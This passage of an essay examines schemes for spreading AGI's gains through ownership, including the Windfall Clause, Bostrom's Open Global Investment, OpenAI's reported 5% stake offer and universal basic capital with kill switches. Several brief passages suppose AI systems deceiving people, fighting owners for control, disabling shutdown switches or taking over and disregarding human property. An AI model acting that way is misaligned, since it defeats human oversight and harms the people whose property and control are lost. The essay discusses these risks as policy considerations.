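A company entitled to 1% of world income would receive about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company earns now, but governments might well tolerate it. If a company claimed half, nearly every government and voter would gain by cancelling the claim. In the table, its shareholders would do better with a claim on 10%. The company could protect a claim on half only if it were powerful enough to resist governments, and then it wouldn't need the claim. A company can therefore coherently seek a large profit, but if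 it seeks an unlimited one, it ends up seeking control.

Critics of the idea that a developer could capture AGI's value go further and argue that building AGI would destroy the ownership claims that gave investors a reason to fund it. Whether they are right depends on who ends up in control.

If nobody controls the most capable AI systems, the critics are right, because the company's success in building AGI would have cost its shareholders their claims. Its earlier revenue would have been useful only if it had paid for work that made this outcome less likely, and harmful if it had mainly paid for faster development.

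If a few people command obedient AI, outside shareholders could lose just as much, but those few would have the control they wanted. They might be the developer's own leaders, for whom years of revenue would have been a sensible way to get it. They might also be officials who had taken over the company, in which case the developer would have built AGI for someone else.

If existing law holds, then the critics are wrong and the developer's main problem is competition. The investor who bought 100 Anthropic shares for $8,300 owns about one part in 180 million of the company. If Anthropic became worth the $30.9 trillion that Lovely calculated for OpenAI, and issued no more shares, that stake would be worth about $171,000. If competition cut Anthropic's profits to an ordinary return, the investor could easily lose money while AGI made the world much richer.

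If voters keep control and spread the gains, the critics are partly right, because a claim large enough to dominate the economy would attract heavy taxes. A developer that wants AGI to benefit everyone would have less reason to object to this than an investor who expected to keep everything. A tax on all developers might even suit it better than voluntary giving, since its rivals would pay too and it could share its profits without falling behind them.

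## Plans to spread the gains of AGI through ownership

A company that kept a very large part of AGI's value could expect voters and governments to try to take some of it, so several people have proposed arranging the public's share in advance. Some of their schemes would give people only an income. Others would also give them votes in the companies that own the machines, and one would let each citizen switch machines off. The schemes depend on different things surviving the transition, such as a company's profits, a court that enforces contracts, or a government that still answers to voters.

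### A promise to give away windfall profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. In its illustrative schedule, the amount a company owed would depend on its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the thresholds would rise as the economy grew.

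| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their worked example is a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit.

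Even a very successful company would pay only a very small share of its profit. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the 1% rate would start at a profit of $120 billion and the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion. In the harder of Peterson's two cases, OpenAI needs about $330 billion of spare cash in year ten to justify its March valuation. If that were its profit, and the world economy had not grown, it would owe $2.1 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% band mainly so that companies would get used to paying while little was at stake. Those early payments would also make it harder for a company to tell a court later that it had never meant the promise.

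Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away so much of the company's money. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where courts let directors make reasonable gifts to charity. To decide what is reasonable, judges look to the tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. Under the schedule, a company whose profit reached 10% of world output would owe about 18% of that profit. In the only Delaware case on this question, the parties valued a company's gifts to a museum at either 7% or 15–17% of its yearly income, and the court approved the gifts without deciding which figure was right.

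O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it, even though the options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. For the clause, they suppose a 1% chance that a company will owe $488 billion every year from 2060. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

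That defence weakens as AGI gets closer. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same amount every year, starting ten years from now, the cost by the same method would be about $170 billion, more than a tenth of what Anthropic was worth at its offering price. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, so their directors would have an easier defence in court than directors of the ordinary companies in the 2020 analysis.

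A company might also sign and then try to avoid paying. If it moved profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the whole group's profits together. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. A harder problem is that a developer can spend nearly all its revenue on research and the next model, and so report little profit while its power grows. Tying the payment to the company's market value would fix that, though the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. In another version, once the company's profits or value passed the threshold, it would issue new shares to a nonprofit. OpenAI's foundation already has something similar, a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold.

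Companies might sign to avoid the punitive taxes or expropriation they could face if they earned a windfall while millions lost their jobs. Other countries would object if a government seized a company that had promised them money. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits on uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

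Under the clause, the public would own nothing. Only the body that distributed the money would have a contract with the company, unless its founders gave ordinary people the right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues list that right as an option, along with elections for some of the people who decide where the money goes. They also say they aren't very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

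### Shares that anyone can buy

In 2025 Nick Bostrom proposed a model called Open Global Investment. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI, investors worldwide could buy their shares, and governments would supervise the companies more closely than they do now. Shareholders would receive dividends and have whatever votes their shares carried.

Much of the appeal is that most of the necessary institutions already exist, including companies, share registers and courts that settle shareholders' disputes. A government would not need to fund its own AGI project, although it could buy shares, perhaps through a state pension fund. The people who now run and finance AI companies would resist this less than nationalisation. Bostrom also likes that a company and its host government would both have to agree before anything went ahead, whereas the government could decide alone in a state-run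 AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Most people cannot afford shares, even when anyone may buy them. Five percent of Anthropic cost $75 billion at the offering price, about half of Kenya's annual GDP. Unless people and countries without savings get help buying shares, Bostrom's model would spread the gains among those that already have savings.

The objection that troubled readers most concerned the companies' existing owners. One reader of Bostrom's proposal had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to encourage another AI race. He thought that founders and early investors had made the future more dangerous, and that the proposal would legitimize their claim to an enormous share of it. A $1 million stake from the round he declined would have been worth up to $1.5 billion at the offering price, before allowing for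 shares issued since.

Bostrom replied that the present economy rarely pays people according to whether they make extinction less likely, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. He suggested that praise and blame might be a better response to what they did. Governments could also tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. He opposed rates close to 100%, which he said would amount to confiscation.

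This answer is reasonable about fairness, but it doesn't deal with incentives. If early investors in a dangerous technology expect to keep most of a vast gain, more people will invest early in the next one. A different reader suggested adding a rule from Robin Hanson, who would make AI companies pay extra damages for certain kinds of harm:

Damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed extra amount and F is a number above 1. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI improving itself, deceiving people on purpose or fighting its owners for control. If M were $10 million and F were 2, an accident that did $90 million of harm and involved five of the signs would cost the company $3.2 billion. Yudkowsky, who expects catastrophe, said he could see this helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A company that could not afford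 the worst case would have to buy insurance, but Anthropic has warned investors that an accident could be too large for any insurer to cover.

Readers also worried that managers would move value out of a widely held company into firms they owned. Bostrom said government officials and heads of charities misuse their positions too, and that the comparison might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge. If investors and governments couldn't remove those people, wide ownership would do little to restrain them.

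### The offer of 5% of OpenAI

The Financial Times reported on July 2, 2026 that OpenAI was discussing giving 5% of its shares to the US government (Ziady 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, CNN). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. Altman and his colleagues reportedly wanted the other leading American AI companies to give 5% as well. The shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

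The talks seem to have been real but at an early stage. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI floats handing US government 5% stake in company* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who called them very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

There has been no sign of a deal since. In an interview published on October 1, President Trump ruled out nationalising the AI laboratories, but when asked about taking shares he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. In late November, Mint's *Maybe I should do it* still described the OpenAI stake as something Altman had discussed in July.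 By then the government had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* does not name OpenAI among them. It also reports that Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, plan to investigate these holdings.

Axios' *Trump* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, payable in stock. People in the industry had discussed stakes of 1–5%. The table shows what each stake would be worth per American if the tax transferred half the company and 340 million people shared the stake equally. The last column uses the $30.9 trillion that Lovely calculated for OpenAI after AGI.

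| Public's part of OpenAI | Per person at $852 billion | Per person at $30.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $125 | $4,500 |
| 50% | $1,250 | $45,000 |

Five percent of OpenAI would be a small gift to each person even if the company were worth $30.9 trillion, about 6% of the world's wealth today.

A wider scheme would raise more. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth about $800 billion, or roughly $2,400 per American. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the price rose 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then own no shares. They want a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion for a population less than 2% of America's and now contributes more to the budget than oil does. Their complaint that the sum is too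 small is fair if AI remains an ordinary industry. If AGI made the six companies many times more valuable, selling the shares within ten years would be a more serious mistake than starting with a small stake.

A government that owns part of a company also has a reason to regulate it less strictly. When the talks became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. With a 5% stake, every delay would cost the government money. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration.

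Past deals show that a government can also take income and control separately. The U.S. government's stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel has gained a lot of value. In U.S. Steel, it took a "golden share" that lets it veto some corporate decisions. The reports of OpenAI's offer describe how Americans might share the money but don't mention a veto.

### From charity to kill switches

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the gains by how much control over productive assets each gives citizens. Philanthropy is at one end, with robot owners giving money away every year because each expects the others to stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

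Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. Under it, citizens influence AI only by voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies within their borders. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens, who directly receive the dividends and vote as shareholders.

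In the most extreme version, each citizen would own a valuable piece of equipment fitted with a device to redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous. They include it to show what complete control over capital would mean.

The order is only approximate, because a fund that votes a 20% block can put more pressure on a company than millions of small shareholders who never coordinate. Also, a grant of non-voting shares gives citizens no more say than cash does. The table adds the Windfall Clause and Bostrom's model to the scale.

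| Scheme | What people receive | What say it gives them | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | None | The donors' goodwill, or their fear of one another |
| Windfall Clause | Donations from very large profits | None, unless the distributor is elected | Reported profits and a court that enforces the contract |
| Universal basic income | Cash | Their vote in elections | A state able and willing to tax |
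| Sovereign wealth fund | Whatever the state pays out or spends | Shareholder votes that the state casts | The share register and a state that answers to voters |
| Open Global Investment | Dividends, for those who buy shares | The votes their shares carry | The share register, across borders |
| Universal basic capital | Dividends | Their own shareholder votes | The share register and limits on selling |
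| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Dividends | Power to stop a machine | Working devices that nobody can remove |

Only the last scheme could still give people some leverage if courts stopped enforcing ownership. People with no work to withhold couldn't strike, but they could use the switches to stop machines. Every new machine would need a switch, though. If the number of machines doubled each year and the new ones had no switches, only about 3% of machines would have them after five years. Like the emergency shutdown of chip production that Salib and Goldstein suggest, switches would also give a hostile AI more to lose in a conflict, so it would have a strong reason to disable them first.

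### Whether payments to people who don't work can last

The usual objection to a basic income is that people would depend on the state's generosity after their labour has stopped mattering, when they may have lost much of their political power. Trammell and Ho take this seriously but think it may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, including the disabled, the destitute and above all the elderly.

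They explain how redistribution could continue among rich people who need nothing from the poor. Each would pay his taxes partly because the others would in effect punish him if he didn't, through the courts that their taxes fund. Such an arrangement need not collapse once the recipients have nothing to sell.

Pensioners are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They vote in large numbers, they worked in the past, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. The owners of an automated economy would not expect to become poor. Payments to people severely disabled all their lives are a better test, because the recipients never had much economic leverage. Those payments have lasted for generations in many countries, but the recipients have relatives who work and vote, and after AGI those relatives would not be workers either.

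Trammell and Ho accept that people might want something firmer than a promise of cash. But people could use their basic income to buy shares, or a family farm if they wanted something tangible, so this alone doesn't show that the state should hand out capital. They give three reasons why the state might still hand it out. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widely spread capital might protect everyone from a few owners with armies of drones, much as the American founders hoped widespread gun ownership would guard against tyranny. A large fund can also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and can vote its shares as a block.

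A government that gives out shares has to decide whether people may sell them. Russia gave most of its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many soon sold theirs for very little. A ban on sales would prevent this, but a share that its owner can never sell is much like a state pension, except that the payment rises with profits and the holder may have a vote.

### Which assets the public would need

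*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 survey by Growiec, Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka, compares these proposals with a range of taxes. In its model, machines need instructions from either people or AI software. Once software can do all the essential thinking, it is plentiful, because companies can copy it onto any suitable chip. Chips and robots then limit production, and their owners receive nearly all income.

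This is a problem for OpenAI's offer, because a share of a company that mainly owns software might eventually pay very little. The six-company version is more promising, since several of those companies also own data centres. A tax on the use of AI models has the same problem as OpenAI's offer. It would reduce inequality at first, while AI companies earned a lot, but would raise less and less as income shifted to hardware. Taxes on consumption could work well during the transition, but would fail if AI systems used much of the economy's output for their own purposes.

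The survey favours universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by taxing capital, and the two can give people identical incomes. If one of ten people owns all the capital and receives an income of 100 from it, the government could take 30% of the shares and divide them equally among all ten. Each person would then receive 3 in income from those shares, and the original owner would end up with 73 in total. Taxing the capital income at 30% and dividing the revenue equally would give everyone the same incomes.

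Unlike a transfer of shares, a tax leaves the original owner with all his shares and good reason to hide income, move it abroad or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than profits. If profits grew 20% a year and the payments only 10%, the payments would fall to about 18% of their original proportion of profits within 20 years, whereas the value of shares rises with profits automatically.

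Governments could also charge companies before they build robots and chips. The survey includes a plan from the AI Futures Project for countries to cap production of both, sell tradable permits to make them and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Companies would find permits harder to avoid than taxes, but only if officials could monitor every factory.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka assume in their comparison that people avoid an AI takeover. They write that if AI systems disregarded human property, the AI would set people's incomes as it liked, perhaps at zero, and redistribution would be irrelevant. They make this assumption to limit their subject, not because they predict it, since Growiec and Prettner's other paper is about extinction. But it limits what the comparison can show. In their scenario where people and independent AI systems each build up capital, inequality among people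 might fall while the human share of the economy shrank to nothing. A policy could therefore succeed by the survey's measure while people lost nearly everything.

### Whether shares follow control

Supporters of ownership can cite its long record. Alaska and Norway have used funds to share oil wealth for decades, and investors in many countries already hold shares in the same companies without needing to trust one another much. A new institution for governing AGI would have no such record, and its designers might not get a second chance if it failed. Wide ownership also gives more people a reason to defend shareholders' rights. A government would meet more resistance if it tried to cancel shares held by 300 million voters than if it tried to cancel those held by a few founders.

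Lermen and Mowshowitz hold different forms of the opposing view, that whoever controls the most capable AI will decide who gets what, and that shares will be worth whatever that party allows. Norway's fund can also support this view, since the fund exists because parliament already had power over the oil. After AGI, a public that controlled the state could get the same result as ownership by taxing capital, as the example of the ten people shows, but a public that had lost control could not count on keeping either its shares or the tax revenue.

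Events in 2026 also suggest that a government can control AI companies without owning shares in them. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back a full release, according to Daily Sabah. Both companies complied, although the government owned no part of either.

Ownership could still matter when nobody is fully in control. If several governments, companies and AI systems could block one another and used existing shares as a focal point for agreement, shares spread across the world would protect far more people than shares held by a few. Shareholders' votes for directors could matter earlier, while courts still enforce them, because directors can influence whom an AI is trained to obey. Bostrom's model would do most to spread control as well as money during that earlier period.

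But the shares on offer carry little control. The founders' single share would outvote all of Anthropic's Class A stock, however widely that stock was held, and Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund it set up to share its gains. OpenAI's reported offer of 5% would leave the government far from a majority. To give the public a say over AGI through ownership, a scheme would have to change who elects the directors and who approves changes to a model's instructions, and none of the developers' proposals does that.
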